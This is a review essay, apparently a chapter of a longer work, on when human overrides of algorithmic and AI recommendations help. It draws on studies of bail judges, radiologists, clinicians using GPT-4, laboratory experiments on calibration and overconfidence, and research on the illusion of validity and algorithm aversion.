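In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied 37,855 bail cases handled by 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city between 2016 and 2020. An algorithm added up points for factors such as a defendant's age at first arrest and past convictions, and recommended detaining the 16% at highest risk. Judges overrode 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain. By law, they were supposed to consider only the risk of *misconduct*, meaning failing to appear in court or being arrested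 again before the case ended.

Judges may override an algorithm because they want to release more or fewer people than its designers did, rather than because they disagree about who is dangerous. To remove this difference, the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate. If a judge released 80% of her defendants, they estimated how many would have committed misconduct if the court had instead released the 80% with the lowest risk scores. Judges worked rotating shifts, so defendants were assigned to them almost at random, which let the researchers fill in the missing outcomes by the method described above.

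On average, the judges' choices raised misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. The researchers estimate that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm and that 69% did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random. The 69% figure is imprecise, with a standard error of 14 points, but the averages also suggest that judges did worse than chance. The misconduct rate was 15.9% among the people they released, compared with an estimated 14.7% if the court had released everyone. Since judges released 83% of defendants, the rate for the remaining 17% would have been about 9%, so the people they detained were on the whole safer than those they released. This result is sensitive to the estimate for all defendants. If the true figure were one percentage point higher, the detained would have had a rate of about 15%, close to that of the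 released, and the judges would still have done little better than chance.

About 10% of the judges did better than the algorithm. This was more than luck, because a judge's performance in the first half of her cases predicted her performance in the second half. The researchers divided the judges into a weaker group, which very probably did worse than the algorithm, and a stronger group of all the others. On average, defendants' misconduct rate was 1.5 percentage points lower than the algorithm's in the stronger group and 3.5 points higher in the weaker group.

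Stronger and weaker judges used the facts available to the algorithm in nearly the same way, which suggests that the difference came from information only the judges had. Most of this information was in a written report that they read before the hearing, which lasted less than five minutes. They usually didn't question the defendant. Weaker judges were more likely to detain people who had no telephone number or an address in another state, though neither is a strong predictor of risk. They were also more likely to release people with aggravating factors that do predict misconduct. In a survey, weaker judges gave more importance to demographic factors such as race, while stronger judges gave more to mental health, drug use and financial resources.

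Weaker judges also reacted to irrelevant information. After they heard the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release, their release rate for unrelated defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts. Stronger judges showed no detectable change.

The strong and weak judges overrode the algorithm about equally often. If judges had known how good they were, the weaker ones should have overridden it less often. Neither experience nor a law degree predicted which judges did better. The only characteristic that predicted performance was a past career in law enforcement, and judges with that background were less likely to be in the stronger group. With only 62 judges, though, this pattern could easily fail to appear in another city.

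All these results depend on the estimates for detained defendants. Without the near-random assignment of judges, the data would be consistent with anything from 0% to 98% of judges doing worse than the algorithm. The 90% figure would also be substantially lower without a statistical correction for chance. The researchers got similar results with several other estimation methods, but they caution that the figures for individual judges are too imprecise to say reliably which ones beat the algorithm.

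### Radiologists

Radiology is a good place to look for useful overrides, because a doctor often knows the patient's symptoms and laboratory results while the AI has only the image. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) tested how much that knowledge helps. They paid 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays from past patients. Each radiologist worked under four conditions: with the X-ray alone, with an AI's estimated probability of each disease, with the patient's clinical history, and with both. Because the cases were old, the researchers could score every answer and avoid the selective-labels problem.

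The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, yet seeing its predictions did not improve the radiologists' accuracy on average, while seeing the clinical history did. The radiologists therefore had useful private information, as defenders of human judgement have long argued, but couldn't combine it well with the AI's predictions.

The radiologists' estimates moved towards the AI's predictions, which helped when the predictions were very certain but made the estimates less accurate when they were uncertain. The predictions also helped radiologists who were unsure but harmed the performance of those who were confident. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this pattern to two errors. The radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight relative to their own judgement, and they treated it as independent evidence when much of it came from the same image.

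To illustrate the second error, suppose a patient has a 50% chance of having a disease before anyone looks at the X-ray. A radiologist sees a shadow and raises the probability to 70%, and the AI also gives 70%. If the two had used separate evidence, the odds would multiply, from 7:3 to 49:9, and the probability would rise to about 84%. If the AI had only picked up the same shadow, the probability would stay at 70%, and a radiologist who moved to 84% would be counting the shadow twice.

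Agarwal and colleagues show that giving the AI's advice too little weight could not by itself make the advice harmful, because someone who underweights good advice still gains something from it. Counting the same evidence twice can leave a radiologist worse off than if she had never seen the advice. Better-calibrated confidence in the AI would not fix this, because she would also have to know which of her evidence the AI's prediction already reflected.

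This experiment measured accuracy by agreement with a panel of five experienced chest radiologists, since most of these diseases have no definitive test. An AI or a radiologist that detected something the panel missed would score lower for it. The researchers tried other ways of setting the standard and got similar results. The participants were also reading old cases and weren't responsible for the patients.

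*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) covers 117,063 scans read by almost 400 radiologists in one American hospital system. The radiologists were checking for *pulmonary embolism*, a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs. The hospitals introduced an AI tool in stages from 2019 to 2022. Radiologists agreed with the tool 97% of the time when it found no clot and 84% of the time when it found one.

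In the first year, radiologists rejected about 30% of the clots that the AI reported. By the second year, this had fallen to about 12%, and it then stayed roughly level. They may have learned from experience that the AI was usually right, or they may have become less careful about checking it. The override rate alone doesn't show which, and the fall was an improvement only if the early rejections had been mostly wrong. Death rates hardly changed after the hospitals introduced the AI, but they are a poor measure of the effect of overrides, which occurred in only about 3% of scans.

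Some radiologists rejected half of the AI's positive findings and others rejected almost none, but part of that spread is probably chance. In the years with AI, the median radiologist read about five of these scans a month, and the AI reported a clot in roughly one in ten. A radiologist with that workload would see about seven positive findings a year, so rejecting half could mean disagreeing with the AI three or four times.

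The closest thing to a check on individual overrides comes from patients who had a second scan within 30 days. When a radiologist had diagnosed a clot that the AI had not found, the radiologist and the AI agreed that there was no clot in 54% of the second scans. There are several reasons not to conclude from this that the first diagnosis was wrong in those cases.

A clear second scan does not prove the first diagnosis wrong, because a clot can disappear within 30 days, especially with treatment. Even when the radiologist and the AI had both found a clot on the first scan, they both found one again in only 36% of second scans. Treating a clear second scan as proof of error would therefore mean counting many of their agreed diagnoses as wrong.

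The patients with second scans were also few and unusual. The percentages that Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues report are consistent with a group of 48 patients, 26 of whom make up the 54%. More than 90% of the patients whose radiologist had overridden the AI to diagnose a clot had no second scan in that time. Doctors presumably ordered one when they were worried or unsure, so this is the selective-labels problem again, because the doctor's decision to rescan determines which patients' outcomes are known. In another 31% of the second scans, the radiologist again diagnosed a clot without the AI's agreement. A repeat diagnosis doesn't prove the first override right either, since a radiologist who has read the earlier report may expect to find a clot.

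The opposite kind of override is just as hard to score. When radiologists had rejected a clot that the AI reported, the radiologist and the AI agreed on 65% of second scans that there was no clot, and on 31% that there was one. The 31% may include clots that the radiologist missed on the first scan and clots that formed between the scans.

### Trials of people and AI working together

The results for bail judges and radiologists fit a broader pattern. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 106 experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Adding the AI tended to help when people were more accurate than the AI, but adding a person to a more accurate AI tended to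 reduce accuracy. Combinations also did worse at making decisions than at creating something, such as a piece of writing.

It is hard for people using a model to outperform both the model alone and people alone. If people are more accurate than the model, they can improve on its predictions a great deal and still do worse than they would have without it. In most practical cases, however, an organisation considers a model because it predicts well. If the model is more accurate than people, this standard is the same as the one for value added, which is whether people improve on the model. The legal review *Man and machine* (2026) describes a 2019 experiment by Green and Chen in which people who saw an algorithm's recommendations made more accurate predictions than people who did not, but were still significantly less accurate than the algorithm.

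Most of those experiments came before doctors had access to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Later trials tested whether doctors do better with these systems, which can discuss a whole case instead of giving a single score. In a trial by Goh and colleagues, 50 doctors diagnosed difficult written cases, using either their usual reference sources alone or those sources plus GPT-4. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the median scores as 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 working alone scored 92%, 16 points higher than the doctors who had access to it.

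Bad overrides may not explain all 16 points. Doctors had to ask GPT-4 for help, and one who asked a poor question may never have seen the answer it could have given, so she had no chance to override it. The researchers suggested that some doctors had written ineffective prompts and that others had dismissed correct suggestions because they conflicted with a first impression, but the trial did not test either explanation.

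*From Tool to Teammate* reports a trial of AI-assisted diagnosis with 70 clinicians. The clinician and the AI each made a diagnosis, and the AI then summarized where they agreed and disagreed. Clinicians who saw the AI's opinion first averaged 85%, and those who gave their own first averaged 82%, compared with 75% for clinicians using ordinary resources. The AI alone scored 90%. The difference between the AI and the clinicians working with it could have been due to chance, so the trial doesn't show whether the clinicians' changes to the AI's answers helped or did harm.

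GPT-4 was more helpful when doctors had to decide how to manage a patient's care. The review *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* reports that it raised doctors' scores by 6.5 percentage points in a trial of 92 doctors, though they took about two minutes longer on each case. This is evidence on whether AI improves doctors' decisions, but weaker evidence on whether doctors improve the AI's. An organisation that compares assisted doctors only with unassisted ones can conclude that the AI helps without finding out whether the doctors' overrides do.

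Trials that use written cases may also underestimate what doctors can add at the bedside, because the AI has the same information as the doctor, who can't notice that a patient looks frightened or is struggling to breathe. In the X-ray experiment, radiologists were more accurate when they had clinical history that the AI lacked. But their results also show that doctors with private information don't always use it well.

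### Aims that the model was not given

A judge may override a model for reasons other than accuracy, just as planners padded their forecasts to avoid shortages. A bail algorithm predicts misconduct, but a judge may also care about fairness or mercy. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) notes that people may see individual judgement as morally better and more legitimate than a rule. If so, a study that scores judges only on misconduct will count some good decisions as mistakes.

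Suppose a judge can release only one of two defendants. One has a 20% risk of misconduct, and the other has a 30% risk but is the only parent of three children. Releasing the parent raises the expected amount of misconduct, but the judge may have known both risks exactly and decided that keeping the family together was worth it. If so, she hasn't overestimated her ability to predict misconduct. If she had instead released him because she thought he was the safer of the two, she would have been making a prediction, and his higher risk score would have been evidence against it.

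The objection is strong where the law allows several aims. Angelova and colleagues say this would make their method hard to apply to criminal sentencing or college admissions. They chose bail partly because judges there had one legal aim. Judges may still have pursued others, so the researchers checked some of the likely ones. When they weighted each type of misconduct by its cost to society, 91% of judges still did worse than the algorithm. About a third of judges treated white and non-white defendants of the same risk more equally than the algorithm did, so discretion sometimes made decisions fairer. But judges who beat the algorithm on accuracy also tended to beat it on this measure of fairness, which means the weaker judges were not generally giving up accuracy to be fair.

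Hoffman and colleagues made a similar check in hiring, where a manager might reasonably choose someone who will leave sooner but work faster. They had records of output per hour for about a quarter of the workers and found no sign that managers who made more exceptions hired more productive people, though the estimates were imprecise enough to allow for a small gain. They could not measure everything a firm might value, but these workers did one repetitive task alone, so there was less to miss than in hiring a manager or a teacher.

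Overrides can also make decisions less fair. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) describes a risk score in Kentucky meant to get more people released from jail before trial. Judges overrode its lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones. Racial disparities grew, and the total number of releases did not rise. The same paper says that in other settings human discretion can correct an algorithm's bias.

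Some of the other aims serve the judge rather than the public. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright found that a lenient recommendation made lenient bail decisions 30–40% more common in marginal cases. She suggests that recommendations change what judges risk by making certain decisions. For example, a judge may expect less blame for releasing someone who goes on to commit a crime if the algorithm had recommended it. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that just before a vote, judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain, then went back to normal soon afterwards. Misconduct changed little. The timing suggests that these judges were responding to the election rather than to new evidence about defendants.

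The model's recommendation also depends on a value judgement about how much risk justifies keeping a person in jail. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), which analyses the first randomised trial of giving judges a pretrial risk score, suggests that the score's recommendations may have been harsher than necessary. A judge who releases more people than such a system recommends may accept all of its predictions and disagree only about how much risk justifies detention.

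In the bail study, the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate, so general leniency of that kind could not have counted against her. Mercy towards particular people could have, and the researchers can't rule it out, because the court data did not record every reason a judge might have for it, such as a sick child at home. But at a fixed release rate, each riskier defendant whom a judge releases out of mercy takes the place of a safer one, who stays in jail. Anyone defending the weaker judges' record on these grounds would have to show that the people those judges released deserved mercy more than the people they detained.

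## Can people tell which of their overrides will help?

The weaker bail judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the stronger ones, apparently unaware that they were worse at it. But even a judge who knows her average record needs to know, in each case, whether she is likely to be right when she disagrees with the algorithm.

Someone who knows she is less accurate than the model overall can infer that the model is more accurate in most of their disagreements. To find the exceptions, she also needs discrimination, the ability to tell cases where her judgment is better than the model's from cases where it is worse.

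Most experiments have tested only whether people know how accurate they are on average. Researchers can test this by asking one question ("How many did you get right?") or by comparing average confidence with average accuracy. To test whether people can tell which of their answers are likely to be right, researchers need a confidence rating for each answer. They also need the model's answers to test whether people can tell which overrides will help.

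### Knowing one's average accuracy

In the most thorough experiment on average accuracy, Caplin, Deming and colleagues (2024) showed 732 online participants 160 photographs and asked how likely each person pictured was to be over 21. Half of those pictured were 16 to 19 and half were 23 to 26. The figures here come from the working paper, *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI*. *Management Science* published the study in 2026.

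In half of their rounds, 493 of the participants saw an AI's estimate beside the photograph. The researchers told them the AI was more accurate than the average person but less accurate than the best. Nobody learned whether their answers were right.

Caplin and colleagues used the rounds without AI to measure each participant's accuracy and confidence. Someone who gives a 30% chance that a person is over 21 is 70% confident that the person is younger. The researchers compared each participant's average confidence with the share of photographs the participant got right. The smaller the gap in either direction, the better the calibration score. Because the score is based on averages, it doesn't measure whether people can tell which of their judgments are more likely to be right.

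Among people working alone, 79.5% were overconfident about their average accuracy, and across the whole group average confidence exceeded accuracy by 10.6 percentage points. The AI's accuracy would have placed it in the top 6% of people working alone. Seeing its estimates raised people's accuracy by 6.9 percentage points, from 65.5%, but 68% of those who saw them would have done better by copying the AI every time.

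People with better calibration gained more from the AI. Among participants who were equally accurate without it, those whose calibration was one standard deviation better gained about 1.4 points more, a fifth of the average gain. The largest estimated gain, nearly 10 points, was for people who had low accuracy and were aware of it.

This doesn't show that well-calibrated people chose their overrides better. Suppose two participants each judge 65% of the photographs correctly, but one is 70% confident on average and the other 80%. The first is better calibrated, but she is also less confident, so she will probably move further towards the AI's estimates. Because the AI is better than nearly everyone, this helps on average, even if she has no idea which photographs she misjudged. Consistent with this explanation, more confident participants did relatively worse on photographs where the AI was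 right, and less confident ones on photographs where it was wrong.

Caplin and colleagues could assign the AI at random but not calibration, so well-calibrated people may differ from others in ways that also help them use advice. The result did hold when the researchers controlled for scores on a reasoning test. The AI narrowed the accuracy gap between participants at the 75th and 25th percentiles by 34%. The researchers calculate that it would have narrowed the gap by 61% if everyone had been perfectly calibrated, because the least accurate people also tended to misjudge themselves most. That calculation assumes that better calibration itself, rather than a related trait, would produce the larger gains.

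In *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, Martin (2026), a co-author of the photograph study, looked for the same pattern among professionals by reanalysing the chest X-ray experiment by Agarwal and colleagues. The reanalysis included all 227 radiologists and converted each probability they reported into a yes-or-no diagnosis. These diagnoses matched the expert panel's 90.1% of the time when the radiologists worked alone and 90.6% with AI, an average gain of 0.52 percentage points. Among radiologists with similar unaided accuracy, those whose calibration was one standard deviation better gained 0.49 points more.

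That is nearly as large as the whole average gain, but it is an association, and a fragile one. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.06 to 0.93 points, and the association is not significant at the 5% level in nine of the 15 alternative analyses that Martin reports. Some of those analyses are less precise because they use far fewer radiologists, and the direction is the same in all 15. But calibration on its own has almost no relation to how much a radiologist gained. It predicts improvement only when the analysis also accounts for accuracy. Martin's main measure of calibration is the gap between average confidence and average accuracy, so it can't show whether the better-calibrated radiologists knew which X-rays they had misread.

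Caplin and colleagues cite an earlier study that pointed in the same direction, *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (Green and Chen, 2019). Its online participants predicted loan defaults and court appearances with an algorithm's help, and could not effectively evaluate the algorithm's accuracy or their own. Either mistake can lead a person to overrate herself relative to the algorithm, but someone who misjudges her overall accuracy may still be more confident in her better predictions.

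*Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) linked people's self-assessment to how they respond when they disagree with an AI. The researchers gave 249 people logic problems with four possible answers. Participants answered alone, saw the AI's answer and could then change their own. In each batch of six problems, the AI was right on four. After each batch, participants estimated how many they had got right. Those who overestimated their score on the first batch had switched to the AI's answer in 32% of disagreements, compared with 53% among those who estimated it exactly. The overestimators' final accuracy was 45%, compared with 61% for the accurate group.

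Part of this result is built into the measure. If everyone guessed that they got four out of six, someone who scored two would count as overestimating and someone who scored five as underestimating, although both believed the same thing. Participants who turned down good advice for any reason would score lower, and so would be more likely to count as overestimators. The underestimators were the most accurate group, at 72%, though they switched about as often as those who estimated exactly. Some of that accuracy was probably luck. Among the underestimators who then took a short tutorial, accuracy fell from 73% on the first batch to 55% on the next.

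Caplin and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring calibration on one set of photographs and the benefit of AI on another. Martin avoided it by predicting improvement on each X-ray case from traits calculated on the other cases. Their results are better evidence that self-assessment matters, and they found much smaller differences than the 16-point gap in accuracy among He and colleagues' participants.

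### Believing that one is better than the model

Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025), in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, asked people whether they or an AI had done better at detecting lies. Their 373 participants each read ten short accounts of events such as car accidents and operations, half truthful and half containing lies. Participants saw a verdict on each account that they believed came from an AI, and gave their own on the same scale from lie to truth. The AI was fictitious, and the researchers set its verdicts to be right about 89% of the time for some participants and 54% for others, and told each group the accuracy of its AI.

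The researchers scored the verdicts by the *area under the curve* (AUC), which here is the chance that a randomly chosen truthful account gets a more truthful rating than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect judgement scores 1. The better model's verdicts scored 0.90, and the verdicts that participants gave after seeing them scored 0.76, so the participants' changes made the verdicts much less accurate. With the weaker model, the score rose from 0.54 to 0.57, a difference that could be due to chance.

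Loconte and colleagues cite earlier reviews finding that ordinary people do no better than chance at spotting lies. These participants nevertheless rated the task fairly easy, at about 3.6 on a ten-point scale of difficulty. When asked to compare themselves with the algorithm, from 1 (the algorithm did better) to 10 (I did better), people with the 89% model averaged 5.95, slightly in their own favor. Across both groups, participants who rated themselves higher relative to the model tended to give verdicts further from the model's, with a correlation of 0.34.

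This study found overplacement against a model by asking people directly, and it also found that their changes made things worse. But the question came at the end and was about overall performance, so it doesn't show whether participants were surer of their better changes. Overplacement also can't explain all their changes. Participants with the better model moved its verdicts of lying an average of 17 points towards the truthful end of a 100-point scale, but moved its "truthful" verdicts only 3 points the other way. Someone who only overrated her own judgement would have no reason to treat the two kinds of verdict differently. A reluctance to call people liars would explain the difference. A bonus for correct verdicts might have offset that reluctance, but the researchers didn't offer one.

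Self-assessment gets harder to interpret when people can ask a chatbot for help. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026) reviews two experiments by Fernandes and colleagues, in which 246 and 452 participants worked on problems like those in law-school admission tests. In the first, people with a large language model scored about three points above a baseline but overestimated their scores by about four. The weakest performers usually overestimate themselves most, but this pattern weakened or disappeared when people used the AI.

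These participants estimated how well they and the AI had done together. Someone who copied every answer from a chatbot because she thought it was nearly infallible would overestimate her score without believing she had improved on the chatbot's answers. The finding is therefore good evidence that people misjudge their results when they work with AI, but much weaker evidence that they overrate their own changes.

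### Knowing which cases one gets right

People don't always overestimate their scores. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), 704 participants took a six-question test and, on average, underestimated their scores by half a question to one question. The study also measured AUC, here the chance that a participant was more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one. The AUC averaged 0.75 in the group with no AI and 0.70 in a group with AI alone, and it was above the chance level of 0.5 in all five groups.

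These people misjudged their totals but still had a useful sense of which answers were right. The scores are rough because each comes from only six answers. About 300 participants had no score because they got everything right or everything wrong. Even an accurate score of 0.75 would not show that someone can tell which overrides will help, because they may be surest about the easiest questions, which a good model also gets right.

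Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2019), in *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration*, came closer to testing how well people choose when to rely on themselves. Participants sorted 100 images, each with ten possible labels, and could hand any image to an AI. They knew the AI's overall accuracy but did not see its answers, so keeping an image meant trusting their own judgment over the AI's. People working alone were right 71.7% of the time, compared with 77.0% for the AI. People who could hand images over reached 74.0%, which was not significantly better than working alone.

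The researchers then calculated what would have happened if a person's answer had replaced the AI's whenever the AI gave its best answer less than a 71.7% chance of being right. Accuracy would have risen to 87.0%. Choosing the right answer whenever either the person or the AI had it would have given 89.9%. The AI was wrong on 23 images, and a typical person knew the answer to about 13 of them, so those were the useful overrides. The rule would have gotten ten more images right than the AI alone, while people deciding for themselves got three fewer.

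In a second experiment, participants rated their certainty about each image from 1 to 4. Among the images they kept when free to choose, they were right 43% of the time at the lowest rating, 52% and 68% at the middle two, and 87% at the highest. Since the AI was right 77% of the time on average, a person should apparently do well by keeping only the images rated 4 and handing the rest to the AI. The researchers explained this strategy to one group and enforced it on another.

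| Condition | Images people kept (per 100) | Final accuracy | Difference from AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| People chose freely | 86.9 | 74.8% | −2.2 points |
| Researchers explained the strategy | 65.8 | 76.7% | −0.3 points |
| Researchers enforced the strategy | 66.5 | 77.5% | +0.5 points |

When a person hands an image to the AI, the AI's answer counts, so any difference from the AI alone must come from the images the person keeps. In the enforced group, people kept 66.5 images, all of which they had rated as certain, and got half an image more right overall than the AI alone. Their accuracy on the images they kept was therefore less than one percentage point higher than the AI's, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

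The 87% accuracy probably gained so little over the AI's 77% because the 77% is an average over all the images, including the hard ones. If a person is certain that a photograph shows a zebra, the AI is probably right about it too, so keeping the image gains nothing. Overriding the AI helps on images that are easier for the person than for the AI, such as a familiar kitchen tool at an odd angle, but the person may be just as certain about the zebra as about the tool. Fügener and colleagues also suggest that some people in the enforced group may have claimed certainty to avoid losing an image.

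Certainty was least informative on hard images. On the 59 images that at least 70% of people got right, average certainty rose steadily with accuracy. On the other 41, it had no detectable relation to accuracy, though the researchers could have missed a modest relationship with so few images. People also handed these images over more or less at random, as you would expect if they couldn't tell which ones they had right.

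Once participants had heard the strategy, they handed over 34% of images to the AI instead of 13%. They were willing to defer, but they still picked the wrong images to hand over.

### Counting good and bad overrides

People rely on their confidence when a model disagrees with them. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 27 people solved visual pattern puzzles before and after seeing an AI's answer. The odds that a participant would adopt a conflicting AI answer were about 42% lower for each extra point of initial confidence on a five-point scale. This result doesn't show whether the answers people kept were right. Before seeing the AI's answers, they averaged 3.66 out of 5 for confidence but got only 37% of the puzzles right.

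Two larger experiments by the same researchers let us count good and bad overrides. Participants saw the AI's answer to ten problems, either alone or with extra information, and then gave their own. The researchers chose the problems so that the AI was right on six. Each group had 20 people. Some solved visual puzzles and others solved logic problems from law-school admission tests. The table converts the reported percentages into numbers of problems per person.

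| Task and extra information | Correct AI answers rejected (of 6) | Wrong AI answers corrected (of 4) | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual puzzles, AI's probabilities | 1.45 | 1.50 | 60.5% |
| Visual puzzles, AI-written explanation | 0.95 | 0.65 | 57.0% |
| Logic problems, AI's answer only | 2.25 | 1.10 | 48.5% |
| Logic problems, AI's probabilities | 2.70 | 1.40 | 47.0% |
| Logic problems, expert explanation | 1.90 | 1.45 | 55.5% |
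| Logic problems, AI-written explanation | 0.65 | 1.90 | 72.5% |

The AI alone would have scored 60% on the logic problems. People who saw only its answers made about two harmful overrides for every helpful one. They also replaced some wrong answers with other wrong answers, which didn't affect their scores. People who also saw an explanation written by the AI made almost three helpful overrides for every harmful one.

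So people's ability to choose overrides can depend on what they are shown. A reader can check a written argument step by step and may find the step where it fails, which gives her a specific reason to reject the answer. A written account of a visual pattern may be harder to check, and explanations did not help with the visual puzzles. This interpretation is tentative, because the groups were small and explanations by human experts helped much less than the AI's.

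The results would also look worse with a more accurate model. Suppose the AI had been right on nine of the ten logic problems, and people who saw its explanations had rejected correct answers and fixed wrong ones at the same rates as before. On average, they would have changed about one correct answer to a wrong one, and fixed the one wrong answer about half the time. So the group that improved most on a model with 60% accuracy would have done worse than a model with 90% accuracy on its own. People might reject fewer answers from a model they knew was better, but they would have to reject far fewer to match its accuracy.

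### Which signals predict a successful override?

A person's confidence in her own answer is the best-studied signal of whether her override will help. It separates right answers from wrong ones better than chance, but Fügener and colleagues' results suggest that high confidence is a poor guide to whether she will beat the model. Low confidence is more useful. When the researchers made people hand the model every image they weren't sure about, accuracy was 2.7 percentage points higher than when people chose which images to hand over. A person who already doubts her answer has little reason to override a model with a good record.

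A person's high confidence may deserve more weight when it comes from information the model lacks. In the X-ray experiment, the AI's predictions helped unsure radiologists but harmed confident ones, which suggests that the confident ones should have relied more on their own judgement. Training can improve calibration, but a well-calibrated person still needs to know whether a case is easier for her than for the model.

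The size of a change is a less consistent signal. The manufacturers' planners were right about the direction more often when they made large upward adjustments, but their large adjustments also included the worst mistakes. In the lie-detection experiment, the people who moved furthest from the model tended to be those who thought they were better than it, so the size of a change partly reflected their self-confidence. A large change is a good sign only if the person usually makes small changes or none and has a specific reason for this one. Yes-or-no decisions lack this signal because every override is the same size.

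A stated reason is by itself weak evidence that an override will help, because people find reasons easily. Forecast planners explained random movements in sales as readily as real ones. The weaker bail judges could have cited a defendant's missing telephone number, which was a fact about the case but a poor predictor of misconduct. This evidence is indirect, since none of these studies compared overrides with and without a stated reason.

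The content of the reason matters more. The macroeconomists McNees studied generally improved on their models most where they had figures that the models lacked. A forecaster therefore has better grounds for an override if they can name a fact that the model doesn't use and that has predicted outcomes in earlier cases.

The model's uncertainty can be a better guide to when to override it than the person's own feelings. Fügener and colleagues' rule used only this uncertainty and scored ten points higher than the AI alone. When they blurred the images, the AI's accuracy fell from 77% to 54%, and the best version of the rule still added about nine points. Cohen and colleagues tested a similar rule on the visual puzzles, accepting the AI's answer when its top two probabilities were far apart and using the person's answer otherwise. This scored 69.5%, compared with 60.5% when the same people saw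 the probabilities and chose for themselves. The rule corrected slightly fewer of the AI's errors than the people did but rejected far fewer of its correct answers. Cohen and colleagues devised it after collecting the answers, so it might do less well on new puzzles.

People don't reliably use a model's confidence when they have it. In the lie-detection experiment, participants moved further from the model's accusations when the model was more confident. The scale explains part of this, because a participant who put every rating near the middle would be furthest from the most extreme predictions. But the scale should have had the same effect on the model's "truthful" verdicts, and for those the distance did not clearly grow with the model's confidence.

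A model's low confidence is a useful signal only if its probabilities are well calibrated. Even then, it gives no warning of a broken-leg case, because the model has no data on the decisive fact. The person then has to rely on her own reason for disagreeing, without support from the model's probability.

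## Why do people expect to beat the model?

The participants in the lie-detection experiment thought they had done slightly better than a model that was right 89% of the time. Psychologists have several explanations for beliefs like this. People may overrate their own information, lose faith in a model when it makes mistakes, or give too little weight to advice from any source. People may also override a model for reasons other than overconfidence, and training them to be less confident would not prevent those overrides.

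### The illusion of validity

In 1973, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described an *illusion of validity*, the unwarranted confidence people feel when a prediction fits the evidence well. For example, people are more confident predicting the final grades of a student whose first-year marks are all Bs than those of a student with a mixture of As and Cs. But evidence is often consistent because it is redundant. Two tests that measure nearly the same thing will usually agree, which makes people more confident even though the second test adds little information. Two tests of different abilities would disagree more often but allow a better prediction.

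In *Belief in the unstructured interview*, Dana, Dawes and Peterson (2013) tested how easily people find such a fit. They had 76 students each interview another student for 20 minutes and then predict that student's grade average for one semester. Before predicting, the interviewers saw the student's earlier grade average and learned that it was the best statistical predictor by itself, so they had a simple model that they could follow or depart from.

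About a third of the interviewers unknowingly got random answers in the second half of the interview. They could ask only questions with two possible answers, and the student chose between these by a secret rule. The answer was yes if the first letters of the question's last two words came from the same half of the alphabet, and otherwise no. For example, "Do you like mornings?" gets a yes and "Do you study at weekends?" gets a no.

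The interviewers still found the answers useful. When asked whether the interview had given them valuable information, those who got random answers averaged 3.31 on a four-point scale, compared with 3.00 for those who got honest answers to the same kind of question and 3.12 for those who could ask anything they liked. These differences could be due to chance, but they don't suggest that random answers made an interview seem less informative.

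The interviews also made predictions worse. Most interviewers predicted a second student's grades from background information alone, and these predictions correlated 0.61 with the actual grades. For the students they had interviewed, the correlation was 0.31, while the earlier grade average alone would have given 0.65. Dana and colleagues attribute the worse predictions to *dilution*, in which irrelevant details lead people to rely less on good evidence.

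The loss of accuracy did not recur in a second experiment, in which 64 students watched recorded interviews. Their predictions were about equally poor with an interview (0.28) and without one (0.26). But the illusion persisted. After the researchers revealed that half of the recordings contained random answers, 19 of the 32 people who had watched one of these random interviews still judged it honest.

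Someone who has just spent 20 minutes on an interview may feel obliged to use it, even if she doubts its value. To check this, Dana and colleagues described the procedure to 169 other students and asked which kind of interview would help them predict most accurately. Although these students had not interviewed anyone, 57% ranked an interview with random answers above no interview. This shows that people overrate interviews, but the researchers did not ask whether the students would expect to beat the formula.

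People responsible for hiring decisions seem to have the same problem. Kausel Vecchiola, Culbertson and Madrid (2016) studied them in *Overconfidence in personnel selection*. According to Scientific American, participants had to pick the better of two candidates, using profiles based on real airline employees. Everyone saw scores for intelligence and conscientiousness, and some also saw interview scores. Those who saw the interview scores were more overconfident.

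Effort can add to people's overconfidence. In *The illusion of validity*, a study of people who wrote interview questions, effort made the questions seem more valid to their writers but did not improve them. A planner who spends an afternoon on a forecast may overrate it for the same reason, especially if the model produced its forecast in a second.

### The model's mistakes and one's own

People may also reject a model after seeing it make mistakes. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked people to forecast from application data how business students had ranked among their classmates, and a statistical model made forecasts from the same data. In the first of five studies, some participants made 15 practice forecasts and saw their own results, some saw the model's results, some saw both, and some skipped this stage. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would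 depend on their own forecasts for ten new students or on the model's.

People who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it. Four of the studies tested this effect, and in three of them it was clear even among people who had seen the model do better than the human forecaster. Yet people's errors were 15–29% larger than the model's when they forecast students' success, and almost twice as large when they ranked American states by their number of airline passengers.

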